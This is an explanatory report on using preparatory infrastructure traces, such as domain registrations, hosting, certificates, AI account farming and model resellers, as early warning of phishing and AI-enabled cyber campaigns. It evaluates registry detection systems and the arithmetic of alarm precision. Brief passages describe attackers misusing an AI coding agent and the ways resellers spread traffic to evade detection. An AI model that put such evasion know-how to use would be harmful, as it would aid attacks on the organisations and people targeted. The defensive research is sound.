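# Infrastructure precursors as early warning of AI-enabled misuse campaigns

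## What preparation for an attack leaves behind, and how a warning is judged

Most cyberattacks require somebody to obtain a web address, rent a server, open accounts and pay for it all, whether the attacker is a criminal group sending fraudulent messages or a spy service breaking into a ministry. Much of this goes through ordinary companies that keep records. An infrastructure precursor is an observable act of preparation that comes before a harmful campaign, which is a set of related harmful actions by one actor over time. Defenders have long tried to use such traces as early warning. Companies that run artificial intelligence (AI) models, and the cloud providers that rent out computing power, now hold similar records about their own customers. Whether those records could give warning of AI misuse depends on who can see each trace, how soon they can see it, and how often an alarm based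 on it turns out to be right.

### One phishing campaign, hour by hour

Phishing is luring people to a fake website, often a copy of a bank's login page, and collecting the passwords they type there. On the evening of 17 September 2020, a text message went out in the Netherlands that seemed to come from DigiD, the login system for Dutch government services. It warned of a suspicious login and gave a link for verifying the account. One recipient was on a research team studying phishing, and *Catching Phishers By Their Bait* (Bijmans, Booij and colleagues, 2021) reconstructs what happened beforehand. Someone registered the domain name about six hours before the message arrived. The fake site was fully working three hours after registration, and within a day it was offline again.

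The team divides such a campaign into five steps, and a different set of observers can see each one.

The phisher starts by getting a phishing kit, a ready-made package of fake pages. The researchers collected 70 kits by following public fraud channels on the messaging app Telegram. One seller was renting out a kit with templates for several Dutch banks at €75 a week. The seller and the channel's members can see this step, including any police officer or researcher who has joined, but the companies that later supply the campaign see nothing yet.

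The next step is registering a domain name. The registrar, the company that sells the name, sees the most, including the customer's stated identity, the means of payment, and whether the same customer has just bought forty similar names. The registry, which operates the whole ending (.nl or .com, say), sees every new name under that ending, whichever registrar sold it. Outsiders see less, and they see it later. For generic endings such as .com, the public can get a daily snapshot of the zone file, the registry's list of active names. Public lookup services also give registration dates, but European data protection law has led many of them to hide the buyer's details and sometimes the date. In *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration*, Lim, Mok and colleagues (2025) tried to find registration dates for 690,502 phishing domains. Lookup services gave a date for 62.4%, and adding zone files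 and other archives raised this to 76.3%.

The phisher then rents a server. The hosting company sees the order, the payment and the internet address the customer logs in from. A card network or the card's issuing bank can see the payments for both the domain name and the server, and if the card is stolen it may also see small test charges beforehand. A phisher can avoid leaving these card records by paying in Bitcoin. Nearly three quarters of the Dutch phishing domains with a known registrar came from one company, and Bijmans and colleagues list its acceptance of Bitcoin among the likely reasons.

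The fourth step is to get a certificate, the small file that lets a browser open an encrypted connection and show a padlock. Certificate authorities enter certificates in public logs almost as soon as they issue them. The Dutch team built its detector on these logs, which were its only real-time public source. The program scored each domain name in the new certificates for features such as a bank's name or the word for "payment", and sent a crawler to the suspicious ones.

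Last, the phisher sends the bait through an email provider or phone network, and the recipient sees it. An email provider may have had an earlier chance to notice something, when the sender opened the account.

The whole sequence moves quickly. Bijmans and colleagues timed the steps for 818 domains that phishers had registered for the purpose. On average, the site came online three hours after registration, the phishing kit followed an hour later, and the site went offline after 40 hours. Phishers had registered only 14% of the names more than a day before the site came online. These figures cover four months of Dutch bank fraud, and other attacks may be slower, since a patient intruder with a single valuable target has less reason to hurry.

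### Two catalogues of preparation

Security teams have a standard list of such steps. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' methods sorted into "tactics", roughly the stages or aims of an attack. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), the October 2026 release covers 227 techniques under 15 tactics for attacks on organisations' networks. One tactic, Resource Development, has nine techniques, and MITRE defines it as establishing resources that can support operations. An attacker may acquire infrastructure or take over someone else's, establish accounts or compromise existing ones, develop capabilities or obtain them, buy access to a network that someone else has broken into, generate content such as lures and fake profiles, and stage this material where it will be needed. In these terms, the DigiD phisher obtained a capability (the kit), acquired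 infrastructure (the name and the server) and staged both behind a link.

The list is more useful for describing preparation than for catching it. MITRE's *Acquire Infrastructure* (2020) says that potential victims cannot easily prevent this step because it happens outside their own defences. It suggests scanning the internet for servers with tell-tale settings and checking registration data, but it also advises defenders to concentrate on later stages, when the attacker's server starts communicating with machines inside the network. That is sensible advice for the victim, but registrars and hosting companies are in a different position because they sell the attacker the infrastructure.

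MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue now lists access to generative AI tools among the resources that attackers acquire. MITRE applies this entry to a September 2025 campaign in which a group probably linked to China used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organisations. Before the intrusions, the group had to get access to the agent, collect open-source hacking tools and set up servers to run them.

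A sister catalogue, MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), covers AI specifically. It began as a list of attacks on AI systems, such as poisoning a model's training data, and its Resource Development tactic still leans toward such attacks. Its entry on establishing accounts is partly about gaining resources for attacks on models, and another entry describes attackers who rent graphics processors, or use free ones anonymously, to develop these attacks. The newer entries cover AI as a tool for attackers. One, from March 2025, covers obtaining generative models, either from a provider or as files to run on one's own machines. Another, from March 2026, covers commercial services that resell access to AI models. MITRE notes that these resellers spread their traffic over many accounts and cloud platforms, which makes malicious use hard to detect.

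Some evidence suggests that attackers tend to use AI early in an attack, when a warning would be most useful. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) sorts the activity of 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity into ATT&CK's categories. Of these accounts, 69% had used the company's models to develop capabilities, mostly malware, and only 6.5% had used them to move between machines inside a victim's network. The sample includes only accounts that Anthropic had caught and could describe in detail, and users it missed may behave differently.

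### Precision, and why rare events spoil it

Any of these traces can trigger an alarm, and four quantities describe how well the alarm works. The base rate *b* is the share of all observed events or accounts that are malicious. The detection rate *D* is the share of malicious cases that the system flags, and the false-positive rate *F* is the share of innocent cases that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are malicious. An analyst working through alerts sees the system's precision, whereas developers of detection systems more often advertise *D* and *F*.

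The four are linked. Among *N* events, *bN* are malicious and the system flags *bDN* of them. The other (1 − *b*)*N* are innocent, and the system flags (1 − *b*)*FN* of those. Dividing the true alarms by all alarms, *N* cancels:

precision = *bD* / (*bD* + (1 − *b*)*F*)

If 1,000 of a million events are malicious, a detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the other 999,000 raises 900 true alarms and 9,990 false ones. Its precision is 900 out of 10,890, or about 8%. The table shows how the same detector performs when one quantity changes at a time.

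| Change | Base rate | Detection rate | False-positive rate | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 90% | 1% | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| Catches every malicious event | 0.1% | 100% | 1% | 1,000 | 9,990 | 9% |
| A tenth of the false-positive rate | 0.1% | 90% | 0.1% | 900 | 999 | 47% |
| Ten times as many malicious events | 1% | 90% | 1% | 9,000 | 9,900 | 48% |

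Raising the detection rate hardly helps here, but reducing false positives helps a great deal, as does looking only where malice is more common, for instance at new names that contain a bank's name. This follows from the odds form of the formula, in which the odds that an alarm is true equal the odds that a random event is malicious, *b*/(1 − *b*), multiplied by *D*/*F*. Even a strong detector, with a *D*/*F* of 90, produces roughly eleven false alarms for every true one when the odds that an event is malicious are 1 to 999.

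Published precision figures can therefore be misleading. This detector's precision is about 99% on a test sample that is half malicious and half innocent, but 8% on the live stream.

The Dutch study allows a rough check against practice. Its crawler visited 7,936 suspicious names, and the team confirmed 1,363 of them (17%) as phishing sites. The true figure could be higher, since the team might have missed sites built on kits it did not recognise. A crawler can visit thousands of harmless sites with almost no burden on anyone, but the same precision would be much harder to defend if every flag meant suspending a customer.

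### Three clocks

Lead time is the time between a warning and a later event, so a lead time means little unless the event is specified. The event is commonly the first attack, the object's appearance on a blocklist (a published list of domains or internet addresses known to be harmful), or the first public report of the campaign. Researchers often use the blocklist because its entries are dated, although victims care about the first attack, which usually goes unrecorded.

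A warning can come well before a blocklisting and still come after the campaign has ended. Lim and colleagues found that names registered for phishing reached a blocklist a median of 16.3 days after registration, so an alarm on the third day would typically come almost two weeks earlier. But a campaign that followed the Dutch timetable would have ended a day before the alarm. *Sunrise to Sunset* (Oest, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), which followed large phishing campaigns from end to end, also found that they lasted only 21 hours on average.

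Some phishers leave a domain name idle before using it, so the two weeks between registration and blocklisting may include idle time as well as slow detection, and the two dates cannot show how much of each. The delay also depends heavily on the imitated brand, with a median of 1.4 days for fake US Postal Service sites and 440 days for fake Microsoft ones.

Blocklists are also incomplete. When Bijmans and colleagues compared the 1,363 phishing domains they found with the database of the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry association, only 77 were in it. Their crawler detected those 77 a median of 11.3 hours before they were listed, but no lead time could be measured for the rest. A system whose developers count only blocklisted domains as malicious can therefore report a high detection rate and still miss most of the phishing.

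Lead over publication is the weakest of the three. The campaign against 30 organisations took place in September 2025, and Anthropic reported it publicly in November. A cloud company that spotted one of the group's servers on 1 October could truthfully have claimed a month's lead over Anthropic's report, even though the intrusions had already happened.

*From Context to Action* (2025) reports much longer leads over the attack itself, from several days to six weeks, in three illustrative cases: a bank merger, the sale of a phishing kit, and wartime donation scams. It proposes a warning phase that starts before the attacker's first scan of a target and draws on signals such as look-alike domains, certificate logs and upcoming events that fraudsters might exploit. The cases make it plausible that a bank announcing a merger can expect fraud around the date, but they don't establish how often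 such signals appear and no attack follows.

### What exactly is the warning about?

Warnings also differ in how much they claim. Some claim only that a domain, server or account is hostile. Others also predict that an attack is coming, and some of those predict which target will be hit. Evidence that something is hostile is often taken as evidence for these predictions, which need much more evidence.

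The Dutch data show that recognizing a hostile domain is much easier than predicting whom it will be used against. A freshly registered name that contains "DigiD" and "unblock" and has no connection to the government is very probably hostile. But its target isn't necessarily the visitor's DigiD account, because the fake DigiD page was a decoy that sent visitors to imitation login pages for a choice of banks. More than half of the confirmed phishing domains (770 of 1,363) named no bank, and a name that referred to one bank sometimes led to an imitation login page for another. Someone who watched only the names could have predicted more phishing against Dutch bank customers, which was true every week, but could not reliably have warned a particular bank that it was next.

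A more recent case comes closer to a forecast. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes criminals who planned to exploit, on a mass scale, a previously unknown flaw in a popular server administration tool. They had probably found the flaw with the help of an AI model. Google's analysts found the attack code first and worked with the tool's vendor to disclose the flaw. The analysts had good evidence that the code was hostile and that an attack was planned. They could identify the targets only as everyone who ran the tool, but that was enough because one fix could protect them all. They write that their discovery "may have prevented" the attack. That caution is right, because when defenders act on an alarm and no attack follows, it is hard to tell a success from a false alarm.

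### The AI counterparts

Some of the classic precursors have an obvious equivalent at an AI company or cloud provider. Google Threat Intelligence Group, for instance, reports automated pipelines that register accounts for AI models and rotate through them to exploit free trials, much as spammers do with email accounts. Others are looser analogies. The pairs are:

| Classic precursor | Possible AI counterpart | Who could see it |
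|---|---|---|
| Opening email or social media accounts in bulk | Account farming: opening or buying many AI accounts under false or borrowed identities | AI provider |
| Renting servers that hide where an attack comes from | Buying model access through a reseller network, which pools many accounts and hides the end user | AI provider, reseller |
| Testing and using stolen payment cards | Paying for AI access with stolen cards, or using stolen account credentials | AI provider, card network, cloud provider |
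| Buying a phishing kit or writing malware | Asking a model to write lures or attack code | AI provider |
| Scanning the internet for weak machines | Unusual patterns of model use, such as thousands of near-identical requests to analyse known flaws | AI provider |
| Renting servers to host an attack | Renting graphics processors, for example to run an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and use out of the developer's sight | Cloud provider |

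## Scoring domain names when they are registered

Domain registration is the best measured of these precursors. Registries record when each name is registered, and blocklists later show which names attackers used. Researchers can therefore run a scoring system over old registrations and count how many of those names it would have flagged on the first day. Several European registries also score new registrations as they arrive, and the results are much messier than in the tests.

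### From an order form to a risk score

A scoring system has to work from the registration order, because there is usually no website yet. The registry for Poland's .pl ending, for example, receives the buyer's name, postal address, email address and phone number, the registrar's identity, the time of the order, and the name servers, the machines that direct visitors to the site.

The system turns this record into a set of measurements, most of which are based on the idea that attackers repeat themselves. *Using Machine Learning to Identify Domain Abuse at Time of Registration* (Robberechts, 2022) lists five assumptions about malicious buyers: they reuse contact details, make up contact details, reuse infrastructure, reuse domains, and register names that resemble one another.

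*BadDomains* (Seweryn, Białczak and Chytry-Trzeciak, 2026) describes a system that computes 224 measurements for each new .pl name. Some test the contact details, such as by looking up the address on a map. Others count the digits and vowels in the name, look for runs of neighbouring keys on a keyboard, or measure how many letters separate it from the name of a company that phishers often imitate. The system also checks how often phishers have used the same registrar or email provider, and whether the phone number has appeared in a phishing case in the past 90 days. Finally, it counts the names registered in the preceding minutes, since a burst suggests that a script is registering them.

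Training decides how much each measurement matters. The developers take past registrations, label the ones that later appeared on a list of known phishing domains, and fit a model that separates the two groups. BadDomains combines the outputs of many decision trees. RegCheck, which the registry SIDN built for the Dutch .nl ending, used a simpler model in its first version, a logistic regression over eleven risk factors:

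risk = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₀ + w₁x₁ + … + w₁₁x₁₁))

Each *x* measures one factor, such as a suspicious string of characters in the name, and each *w* is the weight that factor received in training. The result lies between 0 and 1, and an analyst can see which factors raised it.

Late labels make training harder. In Poland, about 80% of detected phishing domains are found within five days of registration. BadDomains leaves the latest five days out of its training data because many new phishing domains would otherwise be labeled benign. The developers retrain the model every day, and it scores new names every two hours.

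The registry then chooses a threshold and an action. It can pass high-scoring names to an analyst, ask the buyer for proof of identity, or refuse the order. It can also keep the name out of the zone file, so that the buyer owns it but it does not work yet. Registries call this delayed delegation.

### PREDATOR, and what its numbers mean for .com

Later work usually starts from *PREDATOR* (Hao, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2016), which is based on the premise that criminals need many domains to stay profitable and keep moving, and that buying so many leaves abnormal patterns, such as bursts of registrations and names that look alike. The system used only information available at registration: a profile of the name (its registrar, the time of registration and the kinds of characters it contains), any earlier registration history, and a comparison with other names bought through the same registrar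 in the same five minutes.

In a test on five months of .com and .net registration logs, PREDATOR detected 70% of the malicious domains at a false-positive rate of 0.35%, typically days or weeks before the blocklists of the time did. Some of the spammers' domains sampled in CircleID's *New Technique Detects and Eliminates Abusive Domains at Time of Registration* (2016) took several months to reach a blocklist.

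Whether a registrar could act on such a flag depends on how common malicious names are among new registrations. Out of 100,000 new names, if 1 in 1,000 is malicious, PREDATOR catches 70 of the 100 malicious names and wrongly flags about 350 others, so 17% of its flags are correct. If 1 in 100 is malicious, it catches 700 and wrongly flags about 346, so 67% are correct. If 1 in 20 is malicious, it catches 3,500 and wrongly flags about 333, so 91% are correct.

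According to the consultancy Interisle (2026), 4.9% of the .com names and 5.8% of the .net names registered in 2025 had appeared on a blocklist by the end of April 2026. If PREDATOR still performed as it did in 2016, which is a lot to assume, about nine in ten of its flags on .com would be right. Even so, Nick Feamster, one of its developers, suggested in Princeton University's *New tool detects malicious websites before they cause harm* that a registrar could wait and look more closely before going ahead with the sale.

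### Two registries, one kind of detector

EURid, the registry for .eu, built its PREMADOMA system to catch a small number of repeat offenders. *Detecting and preventing domain name abuse in .eu* (Desmet and Van Wesemael, 2019) traces 80% of malicious .eu registrations in 2015 and 2016 to at most 20 campaigns. One campaign used a single fake buyer for 41 days. Another lasted more than eight months and used 98 fake buyers to register domain names made of two or three Dutch words, in batches of 8, 16, 24 or 32. PREMADOMA takes a majority vote among three models. Two use the reputation of the registrar, email provider and other services behind an order, and the third groups registrations with similar details.

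On past data, PREMADOMA detected 66% of malicious registrations at a false-positive rate of 0.30%, and 85% of the registrations it flagged were malicious. In live use from July 2017 to December 2018, it detected 86%, but the false-positive rate rose to 2.86%. Some of those false positives were probably correct, because a flagged name counts as an error if the blocklists missed it, whether it was quietly hosting an attack or the buyer never used it. Blocklists had caught 95% of the names in the 41-day campaign but only 27% of those from the 98 invented buyers. Spooren, Vissers and colleagues (2019) credit the system with helping to take down 58,966 registrations in 2018. EURid (2019) launched it publicly that December as the Abuse Prevention and Early Warning System.

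RegCheck covers .nl, a much cleaner top-level domain, where only 0.15% of new names draw an abuse report within 30 days. *Assessing the risk of new .nl registrations using RegCheck* (APNIC, 2023) describes SIDN's first tests. A set of rules written by hand with the registry's abuse analysts found 9% of the malicious names, and barely one flag in 200 was correct. The logistic regression found 48%, and 22% of its flags were correct. SIDN set the threshold to suit the analysts' workload, since they could check about ten buyers a day on top of their other duties. In three weeks of live use in late 2022, RegCheck flagged 181 of 43,000 new names, and the analysts judged 38 of those (21%) to be risky. Among the flagged names, a higher score did not make a correct flag more likely, so raising the threshold would not have improved precision.

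| System and data | Detection rate (*D*) | False-positive rate (*F*) | *D*/*F* | Base rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PREDATOR, .com and .net, past data | 70% | 0.35% | 200 | 0.1% to 5% (assumed) | 17% to 91% |
| PREMADOMA, .eu, past data | 66% | 0.30% | 220 | 2.5% | 85% |
| PREMADOMA, .eu, live 2017–18 | 86% | 2.86% | 30 | about 8% | 72% |
| RegCheck, .nl, past data | 48% | about 0.25% | 190 | 0.15% | 22% |

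RegCheck's false-positive rate and the base rate for PREMADOMA's live period are calculated from the other figures with the precision formula. On past data, all three systems have a *D*/*F* of about 200, so they separate good names from bad about equally well. RegCheck's precision is a quarter of PREMADOMA's because a far smaller share of .nl registrations is malicious. At .eu's base rate, RegCheck's precision would have been about 83%. During PREMADOMA's live period at .eu, its *D*/*F* fell to a seventh of its earlier value, but its precision fell only from 85% to 72% because very large campaigns had raised the base rate.

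### What happens to someone whose name is flagged

At .nl, a domain name that RegCheck flags usually goes live before analysts review it. If they agree with the flag, they ask the buyer to prove their identity and take the name offline if the buyer fails to do so. SIDN Labs (2023), the registry's research arm, reports that from January to September 2023 RegCheck's flags led to identity checks on 1,100 names under one article of SIDN's terms, and the buyers of 56 proved their identity. Under another article, the flags led to checks on 390 names, and the buyers of 28 proved their identity.

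So around 95% of the checked names had a buyer who did not prove their identity. That is encouraging, but it overstates the system's accuracy, because the analysts had already thrown out most of the flags, and an innocent buyer of a cheap name may ignore a demand for a passport. According to SIDN's *Privacy Policy RegCheck* (2023), the software will also be able to start an identity check by itself when a registration looks very probably risky, though the policy leaves open whether staff should switch this on.

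Acting on flags also makes a system harder to evaluate. From February to June 2023, RegCheck flagged only 46 of the 488 new .nl names that appeared in the abuse feed of Netcraft, a security company (van den Hout, 2023). That is 9%, compared with 48% in the test. The detector may have become worse, but the share also falls when SIDN takes a flagged name offline before anyone reports it, because the name then never appears in Netcraft's feed. Measured precision also depends heavily on who judges the names. Netcraft reported 2% of the flagged names, while SIDN's analysts considered 20% of those they reviewed to be high-risk.

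DNS Belgium, the registry for .be, developed RegCheck jointly with SIDN but uses it differently. Since March 2024 it has scored each registration in real time, and a suspicious name does not work until the buyer has proved their identity. According to DNS Belgium's *Blocking suspicious domains before they go live* (2025), the registry can find 80% of fraudulent registrations by holding roughly 30% of all registrations. SIDN, by contrast, flagged 0.4% of new names in its live trial.

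The Belgian setting leads to many checks on innocent people. In an earlier set of .be registrations that DNS Belgium had labelled for training, 1.64% of names were malicious. At that base rate, fewer than one in twenty held names would be malicious. DNS Belgium appears willing to accept many such checks. Maarten Bosteels, its head of research, said in SIDN Labs' *DNS Belgium and SIDN collaborate on ML project* that sending 200 identity requests to prevent 20 malicious registrations was worthwhile. That would be a precision of 10%.

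In the seven months after RegCheck launched, there were 30% fewer malicious .be registrations than in the same months a year earlier. This comparison can't separate RegCheck's effect from other changes, and attackers in this market move around a lot.

### When the attackers move elsewhere

Results from Poland show how much such movement can distort the figures. In tests on past data, BadDomains had an F1 score of 0.79 (F1 combines precision and detection rate on a scale from 0 to 1). Soon after Seweryn and colleagues put it into service in November 2024, it scored 0.17. The version of PREMADOMA they adapted for comparison fell from 0.42 to 0.12.

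Phishing domains had dropped from 0.85% of new .pl registrations to 0.15%, while the full national warning list was growing slightly faster than before. Phishers had moved to other domain endings. Seweryn and colleagues suggest that the warning list, and close cooperation between the registry and the national incident-response team, may have made .pl less profitable for phishers. If so, the defence had some success even though the detector scored poorly.

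The team responded by lowering the threshold automatically when recent phishing was so scarce that the default was too strict. From April to July 2025, the system found 59 of 242 known phishing domains (24%) and flagged 94 others, for a precision of 39%. The team learned of nearly four in five of the 59 from BadDomains before any other source reported them, and no other source reported eight of them. Sixteen of the 94 supposed false alarms also showed signs of phishing. Analysts check every flag before anyone blocks a name, so the rest took up staff time but did not harm the buyers. One weakness of the live figures is that names BadDomains finds can be added to the list of known phishing domains used to measure its performance.

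### Batches and bargains

Registries have buyers' details, but privacy rules have closed much of the public record to outsiders. Researchers at the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), which oversees generic endings such as .com, have tested how much can be detected without those details. *Detecting Malicious Domain Registration Batches*, by Cheadle, Gañán and colleagues, used 16.6 million registrations from January to March 2025. The researchers grouped names that shared a registrar and name servers, then looked within each group for runs of orders no more than about five seconds apart. To be safe, they kept only batches of 10 to 1,000 names whose spelling also showed a common pattern.

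This strict method put 16% of all new names in batches. The share was 24% for phishing domains, 46% for spam domains, and only 14% for domains that control malware on infected machines. Cheadle and colleagues think the last figure may reflect an effort to protect valuable domains from detection. Being in a batch is weak evidence of abuse by itself, because phishing domains are only about one and a half times as likely to be in one as new names in general, and some registrars sell more than half of their names in batches with hardly any reported abuse.

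Once one name in a batch turns out to be malicious, the others become much more suspect. The method could have flagged 23,000 of the 102,000 malicious names in batches earlier, because another name in the same batch was already on a blocklist. It also flagged 266,000 names that were on no blocklist. A manual check of a sample found no wrongly flagged batch. These gains assume instant access to registration data, but the data that Cheadle and colleagues used arrives one to seven days late. The method also cannot help victims of the first malicious name found in a batch, which has to be caught by other means.

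Attackers also prefer certain registrars. *INFERMAL* (Nosyk, Korczyński and colleagues, 2024) matched 14,474 phishing domains from 31 registrars with the prices and conditions offered on the day of purchase. In its statistical model, each dollar off the price was associated with 49% more malicious registrations, and free services such as web hosting were associated with 88% more. Registrars that let software open accounts or buy names through an API had 401% more. Strict conditions on who may register were associated with 63% fewer. How fast a registrar took down reported domains made little difference, probably because even a short-lived site can collect enough passwords to pay for itself.

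These are associations, and a registrar with an API may differ from others in ways the model does not cover. Still, they help explain why base rates vary so widely. Interisle found that blocklists included under 5% of the names that GoDaddy, the largest registrar, sold in 2025, but 88% of those sold by one small competitor. More than a third of the new names under .top were on a blocklist. With PREDATOR's error rates, about 99% of the flags on .top would be correct, compared with under a quarter of those on .nl, so a single threshold for the whole internet would make little sense.

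### How much warning does a registration give?

The largest recent measurement is *A Longitudinal Study of Recently Observed Malicious Domains* (Mashood and Nabeel, 2026). It covers 1.52 million domains that at least five security scanners considered malicious and that first appeared between January and May 2026 on VirusTotal, a service that pools many scanners' verdicts. Attackers seemed to have registered about 89% of these domains themselves. Among those with a usable registration date, the median age at first detection was 60 days. Scanners detected 7.4% within a day of registration and 29.9% within a week, and a tenth were more than 403 days old when first detected.

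A perfect alarm at registration would have preceded the first detection by the domain's age at that detection. That lead is two months or more for half of the domains and a day or less for 7.4%. Like delays to blocklisting, these ages include both idle time and slow detection, so they do not measure the lead over the first attack. The alarm would be most useful for a domain that began stealing from people on the day it was registered. If that domain went undetected for two months, the alarm could have prevented two months of theft.

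The ages also cover only domains that scanners caught. In May 2025 the FBI published more than 332,000 domains it had linked to FUNNULL, a company under US sanctions for supplying infrastructure to online scammers. Interisle found only 57% of them on the blocklists it follows. Including the missing domains could make the median age higher or lower.

For the fastest attacks, the registry's choice of action matters more than the score. Bijmans and colleagues found that Dutch bank phishers had their sites online an average of three hours after registration. BadDomains scores new names every two hours and then passes the ones it flags to analysts, so a fraud of that kind might be well under way before anyone looks. Delayed delegation avoids this problem because a name that does not work yet cannot receive visitors. It also gives the registry time to demand proof of identity, which means a short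 wait for an honest buyer but stops a criminal's campaign.

### Where the signal fails

The most basic gap in this scoring is that it misses attacks that need no new domain. Criminals also break into ordinary websites and use them to host their pages, and the registrations of those domains had nothing suspicious to score. Mashood and Nabeel put 10.7% of their malicious domains in this category, nearly all because the domains were at least three years old when a scanner first flagged them. This rule is rough and will wrongly include some domains that attackers registered themselves and held for years before using.

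Some criminals also leave new names unused for months because many security filters distrust young domains, according to Interisle. It counted 2.32 million names registered in 2024 that did not reach a blocklist until the second half of 2025. In principle, this delay should not affect a score computed at registration, but it can cause malicious names to be mislabelled in the training data. In its tests, SIDN treated any name without an abuse report in its first 30 days as legitimate. If .nl resembled the domains that Mashood and Nabeel studied, more than half of the malicious .nl names would have entered the training set labelled as legitimate.

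Phishing pages on free subdomains are harder still to spot. Many hosting services give each customer an address of the form customer.service.com, so a phishing page there requires no new domain registration. The same applies to AI website builders that publish users' pages under their own domain, because the registry records only that domain. In Poland, the share of .pl entries on the warning list that were plain registered names fell from 51% in the earlier period to 28% in the later one, as phishers moved their pages to subdomains, often of domains they had registered themselves. Seweryn and colleagues recovered some of these cases by tracing the pages back to the registered domain, which works only if the attacker owns that domain.

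All of these systems work best against people who register many names. PREMADOMA looks for campaigns, and SIDN gave that as one reason for building RegCheck, which was also meant to catch a scammer who buys a single name. Someone who buys one plausible name at an ordinary registrar, with consistent contact details and no link to an earlier case, looks like any other customer. Spies with a few chosen targets can work this way, and so can a criminal targeting one rich company.

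### Rules for bulk buying

A registry's obligations to act on such signals depend on which domain ending it manages. Country registries such as SIDN and DNS Belgium set their own policies under national law. ICANN's contracts set the rules for generic endings and, as Nosyk and colleagues note, have required registries to deal with abuse proactively since April 2024. Some sellers have tightened access voluntarily. By June 2024, GoDaddy had restricted parts of its API to customers who already held a minimum number of domains or paid for a discount club.

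Linked domains are the more pressing question, because the evidence about them is strong and the response has been weak. Interisle examined the domain ending .loan, which grew from 7,000 names to 132,000 between January 2024 and September 2025, mostly through malicious registrations. It started with 76,892 names on blocklists and found almost 32,000 more with the same registrar, hosting, timing and naming pattern. Registrars and the registry had removed only about 7% of the blocklisted names before renewal and had suspended none of the linked names. Registrars could have found the linked names more easily than Interisle did, since they also hold buyers' contact details, payment records and IP addresses.

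ICANN researchers are considering a public service that would show which other names are in the same batch as a known bad one. They caution that the method needs refining before it is used for enforcement, for example by requiring that a minimum share of a batch already be on blocklists. Interisle presented its findings to ICANN's board in June 2026 and called for better policies. It warned that without them, the new domain endings due from 2027 will give criminals a larger supply of cheap names.

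## Servers, hosting and scanning before an attack

A newly registered domain name does no harm until it points to a server. Outsiders can then see much more than they could at registration, even without the registrar's customer records. They can look up the name's internet address, which other names share that address, and who runs the network, and they can connect to the server to see how it responds.

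### Bad neighbourhoods and familiar machines

Every internet address belongs to a network, usually run by a hosting company or an internet provider, and hostile sites cluster far more in some places than in others. *MANTIS* (Deniz, Nabeel and colleagues, 2025) measured this with passive DNS, an archive of the addresses that domain names have pointed to. About 0.2% of the names in a general sample were malicious, compared with 6.3% of the names around addresses that had hosted malicious ones. Attackers also reuse addresses, because scripts set up their sites and draw on the same pool of servers. On a given day, more than 80% of the addresses hosting malicious names had already done so in the previous week.

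Such measurements are only sound if someone records the address while the site is live. *Infrastructure Patterns in Toll Scam Domains* (Munny, Alam and colleagues, 2025) studied 67,907 fake road-toll domains that the State of Oklahoma had confirmed as scams. Suspended domains appeared to share their address with an average of 37,893 others, compared with 15,340 for active domains. An average that high requires more than half of all the domains studied to share one address. Suspended domains no longer point anywhere, so some of the apparent sharing may come from blank entries counted as a shared address.

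The server itself can also reveal an attacker. Malware usually takes instructions from a control server, and many attackers run ready-made control software on theirs. Each package tends to respond to connections in its own way, such as with a default certificate or an unusual combination of settings. An analyst who has examined one such server can search scans of the whole internet for others that respond identically. This can find a control server before an attack, because the server has to be running before the malware contacts it. Servers that share a certificate other than the package's default probably have the same owner. Otherwise, a match shows only which software the server runs, and companies that test their clients' defences with permission use some of the same packages.

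### Searching outward from known bad addresses

MANTIS uses the neighbourhood effect in a daily search. It starts with about 3,000 domains that VirusTotal's scanners have just flagged and that attackers seem to have registered themselves. It looks up the IP addresses these domains point to, then up to 200 of the domains most recently seen on each address, and then the other addresses those domains use. It then maps the links between the domains, addresses, address blocks and hosting networks.

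The system also checks whether each name contains a well-known brand, how many names share each address, and how long and how often people have been looking them up. A graph neural network, a model that learns from linked data, then updates each item's description three times using information from the items linked to it. A domain's score therefore depends on its own features, its addresses, and the other domains at those addresses. The developers retrain the model every day on the past week's data.

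The links alone are poor evidence. When Deniz and colleagues gave four kinds of model only the links, the models wrongly flagged between 12.8% and 21.1% of innocent domains, because attackers and ordinary customers often share hosting. With the measurements added, MANTIS detected 86.9% of malicious domains at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, or 95.6% at 0.5%.

Flags are more reliable around known bad addresses because a larger share of the names there are malicious. At the stricter setting, about 64% of flags would be correct among names in general, where 0.2% are malicious, compared with about 98% around known bad addresses, where 6.3% are malicious.

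The test was probably easier than real-world detection, because the set of innocent domains left out many of those most likely to cause false alarms. The researchers removed domains that imitated brands, had invalid certificates or showed no working website, and kept only those that no scanner had flagged.

The team's check on live results is more convincing. It followed 1,000 domains that MANTIS had flagged on 8 September 2022, and after two months at least one VirusTotal scanner had flagged 82.3% of them. An expert reviewed the domains that few or no scanners had flagged and that still had a working website, and found 12 false alarms. The team reports this as a precision of 98.8%, which counts domains without a working website as correct, although nobody could examine them. If all 177 domains that no scanner had flagged were innocent and the rest malicious, precision would be about 82%,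 which is still high for a system that doesn't use a site's content.

MANTIS detected newly registered malicious domains an average of 3 days and 17 hours after they first appeared in DNS records, while VirusTotal took more than eight days. MANTIS's average is still too late for phishing as quick as the Dutch campaigns, though it flagged some domains before their sites were up. Of the 1,000 domains, 77.9% pointed to a working address when MANTIS flagged them, and 91.5% did four days later.

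### What the 317 days contain

MANTIS mostly catches mass-market crime. State-linked spies and similar groups, which security companies call advanced persistent threats, choose fewer targets and stay longer. In *From Concealment to Exposure*, Avgetidis, Faulkenberry and colleagues traced the servers of 405 such groups over a decade. They took 31,398 domain names from 2,188 public reports and looked up where each had pointed during that time.

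A single domain name can have a long list of past addresses. Some belong to a previous owner and some to the registrar's placeholder page. After discovery, the name may point to a sinkhole, a server that investigators use to catch traffic from infected machines. Atropos is a classifier designed to pick out the addresses that attackers had used. It uses 22 measurements, including how many other names shared the address and how long before the public report the address first appeared.

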